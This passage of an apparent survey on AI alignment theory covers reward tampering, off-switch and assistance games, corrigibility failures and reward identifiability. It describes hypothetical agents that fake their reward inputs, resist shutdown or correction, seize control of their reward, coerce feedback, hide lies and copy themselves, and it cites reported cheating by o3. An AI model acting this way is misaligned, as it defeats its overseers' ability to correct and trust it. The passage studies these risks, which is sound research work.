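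A reinforcement learner that uses the box can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, an intact agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, while an overwritten agent gets 0. The agent therefore maximises reward by keeping its program intact, and the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. It can still watch for threats because it changes only the reward part of its input.

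Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, and they assume the agents have already explored enough to suspect that a box exists.

### The signal and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would discover such an opportunity on its own. In their example, the designers have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

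Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If it receives a reward of 1, the first hypothesis is false. But no experiment could refute the idea that reward depends on the signal, because all the agent's evidence about reward arrives as that signal.

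One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designers could hold up the paper themselves and tell the agent that such rewards don't count. They would have to tell it through a physical channel, such as a second button. The agent could then hypothesise that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing that button, which also fits all the data. Cohen thinks repeated moves of this kind might make the signal hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like people to study this.

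The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so looks for information when the information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Experiments are cheap.
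5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. If people try to stop it, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably win.

The bias would have to be strong to stop the agent from testing the signal hypothesis. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, faking the number would earn 1 if the signal hypothesis is true, and the agent has 10,000 steps left. If it gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%, finding out is worth about 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, while a test that wastes one step loses 0.6. At a probability of one in a million, finding out is worth 0.004, so the agent never runs the test. Cohen accepts that a chess program would probably never run it either, since "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it. He expects the bias to disappear in agents whose work already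 requires them to understand cameras and computers.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere, and the other two make that interference catastrophic. People would switch off an agent they caught holding paper in front of its camera, so an agent that plans far ahead would either behave well or first make sure that nobody could stop it. In the second case, it would keep seeking more energy, because it could always use more to guard against smaller risks. Cohen's example is a defence against comets, which might cut the agent's chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People would prefer to use some of that energy to grow food.

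Cohen's remedies work by making an assumption false. An agent that maximises only the next hour's rewards has little time to benefit from an experiment, but it might try to break the clock that ends the hour. Cohen would therefore seal the agent in a room with its operator and have it maximise only the rewards that arrive before the door opens. Another design judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. Some hypothesis will predict disaster for a plan unlike anything tried before, so the agent avoids it. Both designs make the agent less useful. The sealed agent, for example, can achieve things only through what its operator understands.

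### Tampering with the function and with its input

Taping down a button and holding paper in front of a camera interfere with different parts of the reward module. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses these two kinds of interference separately and calls both *reward tampering*. In *function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, or corrupts the feedback that trains the rule. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule alone and feeds it false information. An agent that finds a high-scoring situation its designers forgot to penalise is doing neither, because the rule and its inputs are both intact.

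Their example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area),

where D and K are settings that can each be +1 or −1. The intended settings are D = +1 and K = −1, but at the start they are the wrong way round, so the agent gets reward for rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The grid also has two squares that flip the settings when the agent steps on them. The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to make both settings +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 per step where the intended function would give −1.

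The grid also shows that tampering is partly a matter of interpretation. To the agent, the two special squares are just squares that affect its reward. Stepping on them counts as tampering only because the designers regard them as part of the reward function and assumed the agent would leave them alone.

### Judging plans by the current function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for function tampering in 2007. When the agent considers a plan, it predicts the states the plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Flipping the settings to +1 no longer looks attractive, because the agent scores the resulting pile of rocks and diamonds with the old settings. The same reasoning keeps Dewey's agent from rewriting U.

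The agent's reason for leaving its reward function alone is also a reason to stop anyone else from fixing that function. An agent that foresees a correction also foresees that its later self will stop doing what its current function favours. In the grid, such an agent goes around the user to avoid the correction and gathers rocks.

Everitt and colleagues describe a second version, based on work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. This agent plans as though it will always follow its current function, even if that function changes. The prospect of a correction therefore doesn't affect its plans, so it neither seeks out nor avoids the user. In the grid, it comes across the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

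Its indifference also has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to protect a good reward function from an accident or a vandal. It doesn't prepare for corrections that it could easily predict, and it may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then clear them out later. The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the function and use it to decide whether to trust the agent, the agent has a reason to change it.

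Agents that treat corrections as evidence about the right function can plan for them, but they may also have some influence over that evidence.

### Basing reward on beliefs

Judging plans by the current reward function does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The current reward function gives the highest reward to covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal, because its input is the agent's view rather than the grid itself.

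In principle, the designers could write a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only if the agent has followed the right sequence of moves. This would be easy for this small grid, where the right sequence is one step up, then right, then stop. But anyone who could write such a function for a real task could program the moves directly.

Bill Hibbard made a more useful proposal in 2012, in which the reward function takes in the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture to its lens knows that it did so, and if its model of the grid is good, it still believes the real diamond is where it was. The agent uses its observations to keep its beliefs accurate, but it gets no reward for a fake that doesn't fool it.

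The designers must then be able to read the beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would favour the opposite behaviour. This is similar to the problem of the diamond-making machine whose model of physics no longer contains atoms. Even if the format never changes, the agent can look for beliefs that the function scores wrongly. Some of its observations must also show whether it has done the task, or its beliefs will contain nothing for the function to score.

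The method also depends on the agent having an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, and compares it to someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues show that designers can combine belief-based reward with the indifferent form of planning so that, under their assumptions, neither kind of tampering helps the agent. The designers still have to find a reward function that expresses what they want. They also have to build an agent that evaluates plans in the prescribed way, but developers who train a neural network don't write the procedure it uses to evaluate them.

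### Whether training produces a wish for reward

These arguments all concern agents that maximise reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects that training by reward doesn't normally produce such agents. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

His case is easiest to see in the simplest policy-gradient method, a way of training that adjusts a network directly. After the network takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the training program changes the network's weights by

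α × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, the symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The reward multiplies the change. It need not be among the network's inputs, and the network need not represent it at all.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot has no history of success at seeking button presses, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button if it later learns what the button does. A clever robot that cares about putting rubbish away might even avoid the button. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again, so less rubbish would end up in the bin.

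Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the conditions of these theorems don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents with high reward and must therefore produce agents that want reward. If reward comes only when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects equally for agents that want rubbish in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people have that as their main aim.

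Turner accepts the older argument about AIXI, which he says "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. He doubts that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. In a later note, he limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of the world.

Cohen replies that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, one with an overwhelming bias towards the intended hypothesis. On this reading, Turner denies the third assumption. But Turner's objection is broader, because a network may have no hypotheses about reward to be biased towards, and then the first assumption fails too.

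Cohen's better reply is about agents that have to learn new goals as they work. To do well, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to find out what counts as success in each one. It can do this only by treating something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal, and it could then interfere with that observation. The argument is persuasive for a general-purpose assistant that takes on new tasks, but much less so for a robot that only ever collects rubbish.

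A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* similarly argues that Turner's claim fails even for policy-gradient methods, because of meta-learning. In meta-learning, training on many tasks produces a network that has learned how to learn, and that network may use reward in ways the outer training rule does not describe.

Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide. It is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually led, so it hasn't had time to adapt human desires to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world can test an agent in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise.

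### Agents that plan with learned values

Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two in *Reward Function Design*. He expects powerful future systems to be planners, and in the designs he has in mind, a planner compares plans using a learned value function rather than the reward function itself. Training gradually shapes the value function into an estimate of future reward, but the two functions can differ on anything the agent hasn't tried. People sometimes change their reward system to suit their values, as when an alcoholic takes a drug that makes drinking unpleasant.

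Byrnes agrees with Turner that a planner need not pursue reward as such, but this does little to reassure him. If training makes the value function match the reward function too closely, the agent learns to exploit every mistake in the reward function, and may for instance coerce people into giving good feedback. If training stops too early, the agent's values may generalise in ways that nobody intended. The next reward would normally correct a bad plan, but it comes too late if the agent has already rewritten the reward function or copied itself onto other computers.

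This was also the subject of his exchange with David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. Their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicts a new generation of agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They treat making such agents care about people's welfare as a problem they know how to solve in outline. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future systems may have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than with language models, but he strongly disagrees that the solution is known.

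Silver and Sutton could be defended by arguing that human feedback would keep such agents well behaved. A young agent is too weak to coerce anyone, so people could punish its early attempts while its values are still forming. Byrnes argues against this too. If reward depends only on behaviour that people or programs can see, the agent can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, so he expects it to learn to avoid getting caught. This argument doesn't assume that the agent wants reward, so it would stand even if Turner were right. It does assume that some of the agent's early lies go unnoticed and succeed, which would depend on how closely people watched it.

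Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent's values would form before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself.

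Reports of language models cheating on tasks do not settle whether Turner is right. Byrnes points out in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that most of the publicised cases of OpenAI's o3 lying and cheating happened in everyday use, when the model receives no reward. The cheating could be a habit from training or have another cause. Højmark and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that later versions of o3 followed the grader's preferences more strongly, which is better evidence against Turner.

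It still falls short of the test Turner has proposed. He would accept that he was wrong if a system trained with standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward, did two things. Across varied tasks, it would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

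## Theory of agents that learn a utility function from a person

An agent with a reward module learns what people want only from the numbers the module sends it. But people also reveal what they want through ordinary behaviour. If an owner takes off muddy shoes before crossing the rug, a robot that sees this has some evidence that the owner wants the rug kept clean, even though the owner hasn't pressed a button or written a rule.

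### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem, so that the learner starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

In the simplest version, the learner is given every state the world can be in, every available action, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the expert's policy. It assigns each state a reward so that the expert's policy is the best possible one. In a more realistic version, it has only a limited record of what the expert did.

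The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the exact condition. Label the expert's action in each state a₁, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for that action, and let Pₐ be the table for another action a. A reward function R makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if, for every a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each state. So the condition means the expert could never gain by taking a different action for one step and then returning to its policy.

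A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes no action better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the next-best ones, and they penalise large rewards to keep the answer simple. These are rules of thumb, and many utility functions may still fit the same behaviour.

Ng and Russell favor having a robot learn a person's reward function, even though copying the person's behavior would be easier, because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the robot's owner always carries cups to the kitchen along the left side of the room, and then moves the sofa there. A robot that copied the owner's movements would walk into the sofa, but one that had learned that cups belong in the dishwasher and collisions are bad would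 plan a new route.

Economists infer preferences for the same reason, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that past behaviour is little help in predicting what people would do under a low tax. Researchers estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then calculated what they would buy under untried tax rates. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16–24%.

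A reward function that reproduces an expert's behaviour may not work in new situations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert even if it never finds the true weights, because behaviour with the same feature totals as the expert's gets the same score under any weights. The algorithm can therefore do well on the roads where the expert drove, but the wrong weights could produce bad driving on a road that forces a different trade-off between speed and distance.

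### Allowing for mistakes

Real people don't always choose the best action, so researchers usually assume that a person is *noisily rational*:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. For any β above 0, the more utility a mistake loses, the less often the person makes it. The formula gives a basis for figures like "nine times in ten", which the earlier example of the loose papers lacked.

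Suppose the robot must infer whether its owner cares more about speed or quiet. If the owner cares about speed, vacuuming is worth 3 and sweeping 1. If the owner cares about quiet, vacuuming is worth 0 and sweeping 2. The robot initially assigns quiet a probability of 0.3, and then sees the owner sweep.

With β = 1, an owner who cares about speed would sweep with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12, and an owner who cares about quiet with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. By Bayes' rule, the probability of quiet becomes

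0.3 × 0.88 / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76.

The answer depends heavily on β, which the designers have to choose or estimate.

| β | Chance of sweeping, if the owner wants speed | Chance of sweeping, if the owner wants quiet | Robot's new probability for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.99 |

Economists use the same formula but, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually attribute the apparent randomness to things the person can see and the observer can't, rather than to error. For example, an owner who wants to finish quickly might sweep because the vacuum cleaner's bag is full. A robot that took this for a mistake would wrongly fetch the vacuum cleaner.

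### Why watching is not enough

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot learn people's reward function by watching them and then maximise it. One is that the robot would adopt the person's goals as its own, so a robot that learns from its owner's mornings that coffee is valuable would try to get coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the robot the permanent goal of getting the owner what the owner wants.

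The other flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if no robot were there. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat. The robot would also ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Their proposal is a game for two players, a person and a machine, now usually known as an *assistance game*. It consists of:

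- a set of states, with the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants and which only the person sees;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and counts equally for both players;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

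At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The machine tries to maximise a reward it can't see, and it learns about that reward from what the person does.

Because the players share a payoff, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, θ is a number between 0 and 1, each paperclip is worth θ, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

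If θ = 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

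In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot knows this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones on every measure. It learned best when it expected its teacher to be good but imperfect. A robot that expected random behaviour could learn nothing, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path. The teachers were algorithms, so the experiment confirms the theory's logic but does not show that people teach this way.

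The shared payoff also gives the machine a reason to ask about θ, just as the household robot had a reason to ask about the loose papers.

### The off-switch game

A machine that benefits from information about θ may also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act at once, bypassing its owner; switch itself off; or defer, announcing its plan and letting the owner either allow the action or switch the robot off.

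Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The owner knows which value is correct. Having the robot off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an owner who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops only the bad action.

So the robot defers without any special code about off switches. The paper proves more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

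Waiting benefits the robot because the owner's decision depends on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 1, half of 2, and the robot would do better to act first.

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision at a rate e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the good outcome a probability p of at least one half, it defers only while e is below 1 − p. With equal stakes on both sides, this means that the robot defers if it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong about the action than it is. A robot that is 95% sure tolerates an error rate of less than 5%, and a robot that is certain tolerates none.

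Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the paper shows that this also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

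*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's probabilities as subjective beliefs about a utility that only the person knows. The game does not guarantee that these beliefs are correct. Suppose a bug makes the robot 99% sure that its action is good, when it should be 60% sure, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts, although at the correct probability acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.

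*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that is harder to correct. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and a *corrigible* system lets people correct it or shut it down.) A robot chooses between a safe course worth 1 and a risky course worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky course is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. That robot expects the risky course to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe course's 1, so it ignores its owner's advice.

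The owner loses 50 in 5% of games, so the average would be −0.6 even if every other game brought the maximum of 2. A shutdown button along the risky course doesn't help, because the faulty robot assigns shutdown a value of 0 and expects at least 2 from carrying on. The robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but stopping isn't the better choice for any value of θ it considers.

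Carey then tries the obvious repairs. If programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the button, the owner can order the safe course, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will, because it expects people to sometimes press the button by mistake. A large reward for shutting down makes even a healthy robot shut down. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutdown leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the button for any small gain.

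Carey's example is a sign error, and he says the argument would change little if the starting probabilities were wrong instead. He asks for a small, separately verified module that can shut the system down even if the rest of the code is wrong, and for a value learner with a slight incentive to keep that module. He doesn't conclude that assistance games are useless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It replaces the single reward with several in strict order of priority, so the agent considers its task only after the safety goals have ruled out some actions.

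### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty about the goal is only a temporary reason to defer. In the off-switch game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources, and then decide.

With the original odds and an owner who errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch and study the owner for a week, which would lower its payoff by 0.5 but tell it for certain whether the action is good. That plan is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the robot prefers it to deferring. After the week, the robot has no reason to defer because it is no longer uncertain about the action.

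If the robot has learned the truth, the owner is better off. The danger is that its rule for learning from people is wrong, so that it becomes certain of something false. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose faulty rule makes it want to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) While the AI is unsure of the colour, it might gain from letting people take over, since they would at least use the right one. But it can do better by asking them. Its uncertainty about the colour was its only reason to obey them, so once they say red, it has no reason to defer and makes red paperclips.

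Carey's faulty robot ignores the shutdown button from the start. Yudkowsky's argument also covers a machine that defers at first, passes every test of its off switch, and stops deferring once it has learned enough about the person's utility function. A machine that can predict this change may resist shutdown earlier, so that it is still running when it has that knowledge.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* claims that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell replied that this is true at most of systems built purely by deep learning. He said that programs like AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, combine a trained network with a hand-written search, and that future systems might do the same. Yudkowsky granted some of this, but answered that such programs pursue goals defined over their inputs or over a fully known world like a chessboard. He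 said nobody knows how to make one pursue actual paperclips rather than webcam images of them.

Another objection in the post was that a learning rule only moves the problem up a level, because designers must now get the rule right. Russell compared the rule to an algorithm for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing the algorithm and proving it correct is far easier than guessing the answer, and nobody would say that it only moves the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he objected that nobody has such a rule, and that a machine with a slightly wrong one still has no reason to let people shut it down.

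Finally, Russell maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. It would start from weak assumptions about what people want and converge gradually as evidence came in. This is a good answer if the starting assumptions give the truth some probability and the model of human behaviour is right, because the machine then becomes certain only as it becomes correct, and people lose little when it stops deferring. Yudkowsky's argument addresses the case where either condition fails, for which an assistance game has no further safeguard.

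How bad that would be depends on the size of the error. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* notes that a machine whose final goal is 0.1% wrong has the same reason to resist shutdown as the paperclip maker. But the harm might be very different. An owner could live with a robot that resisted shutdown if it only slightly overrated tidiness, like the one in the earlier example of tidying and plants. So the objection is most serious if human values are fragile or if the learning rule leaves something out entirely.

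### When the person sees less than the machine

The off-switch game assumes that the owner knows whether the proposed action is good. Suppose instead that a robot is about to vacuum and is 95% sure the noise will do no harm, because its camera shows that the baby is awake. The owner, who is downstairs and believes the baby is asleep, reaches for the switch. By the rule above, the robot should defer only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. Someone guessing from downstairs will probably err more often than that, so the robot vacuums anyway.

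If the camera is right, the owner has lost nothing. But a robot that had mistaken a doll for the baby would behave the same way, and the owner couldn't tell which had happened without going upstairs. A well-designed robot would send the owner the picture, since that would make the owner's decision more reliable and deferring to the owner more valuable. This gets harder when a person can't easily check the evidence.

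*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will obey shutdown requests if several conditions hold. One is that the person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better. The owner downstairs violates this condition. Another is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Otherwise, it can misread a justified command. For example, if the owner sees smoke coming from the robot's back and the robot doesn't realise that the owner can see it, the robot may mistake the command for an error.

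### How far the games can be solved

To use an assistance game, designers need a way to compute good strategies. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduced the game to a planning problem for a single coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. With 10 possible values of θ and 5 actions for the person, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million, to choose from at every step.

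*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. It solved larger games than earlier methods had, and teaching emerged in the solutions without anyone programming it in. But planning over everything the robot might come to believe was still too slow for most practical tasks.

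Two papers from July 2026 go further by restricting the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a short game that the players repeat many times. In each round the person sees the current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. As they play, they have to develop a shared code in which each of the person's actions both achieves something and signals to the assistant what to do.

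With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The algorithms avoid searching them all by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu, with one response for each thing the person might do. The person picks the best item for the current preference. Each new item adds less as the menu grows, and these diminishing returns make an efficient approximation possible. In the long run, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

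Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. This limit applies to the hardest games, and many ordinary ones may be easier. Learning is faster if the players agree on a code beforehand. Halving the average shortfall then takes about 4 times as many rounds, which is close to the best possible, rather than roughly 16 times as many.

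These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too. The person must work out good strategies for both players and change plans only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The sequence of preferences must also not depend on the assistant's actions, so they don't cover an assistant that changes what people want. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, so somebody still has to build a reward module.

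In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) look for games in which one action by the person can settle what the goal is. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The goal is either a square, which needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the square, and the person places a block at the side. Someone acting alone would always do this for a square and half the time for an L. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner therefore raises the probability of the square only to

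0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot puts its block on top and completes an L. It would also have built an L if the person had started on top. If the robot's starting probability that the person wants a square is below one-third, a person who wants one can't get it, however rationally they act.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person thinks about how a simple robot would react. Someone who wants an L would place the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean a square, and completes the square. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game if every goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by signalling. The strategy also takes little computation. But a game with more goals than actions can't meet the first condition, and the proof assumes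 players who are almost perfectly rational.

The method also depends on people placing blocks in a way that teaches the robot their goal. If a quarter of people want the square and the rest want an L, the ordinary learner always builds an L and is right 75% of the time. The new robot is right every time with people who signal as expected. With people who place blocks as if they were alone, it builds a square for half of those who wanted an L, and is right only 62.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this robot is still easier to control, since a person can always get the desired shape by choosing the right first move. In their paper, "corrigible" means that the person can steer the robot to any goal on its list, so corrigibility offers no protection when the right goal is missing from the list.

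## Theory of what human behaviour and judgement leave undetermined

A robot can learn the right goal only if the evidence favours that goal over the other candidates. More evidence usually helps, but if two candidates predict exactly the same behaviour, the robot can't find out which is right however long it watches its owner. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would single it out. Behaviour alone never makes a reward function fully identifiable, and the consequences range from trivial to very serious.

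### Different rewards, same behaviour

Besides the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour, an observer can't rule out a rescaled one, because doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number (0 if the task ends there), and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

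R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high Φ and repays it on leaving, with interest for the delay.

Suppose the owner always moves dirty cups from the table to the sink and then to the dishwasher. Getting a cup into the dishwasher is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 40 for a cup in the sink and 0 for a cup anywhere else.

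| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table to sink | 0 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |
| Sink to dishwasher | 10 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| Leave in sink for one more step | 0 | 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4 |

A robot that planned with the shaped reward would load the dishwasher just as the owner does, even though that reward seems to describe someone who loves a full sink and hates the dishwasher. The owner's usual plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 36 − 0.9 × 30 = 9 under the shaped one. Leaving the cup in the sink for ever is worth 0 under both, because under the shaped reward the endless run of −4s cancels the 36.

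*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that behavioural data, however rich, cannot remove this ambiguity. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If a robot only has to find the best policy for the environment in which it watched its owner, most kinds of data are good enough.

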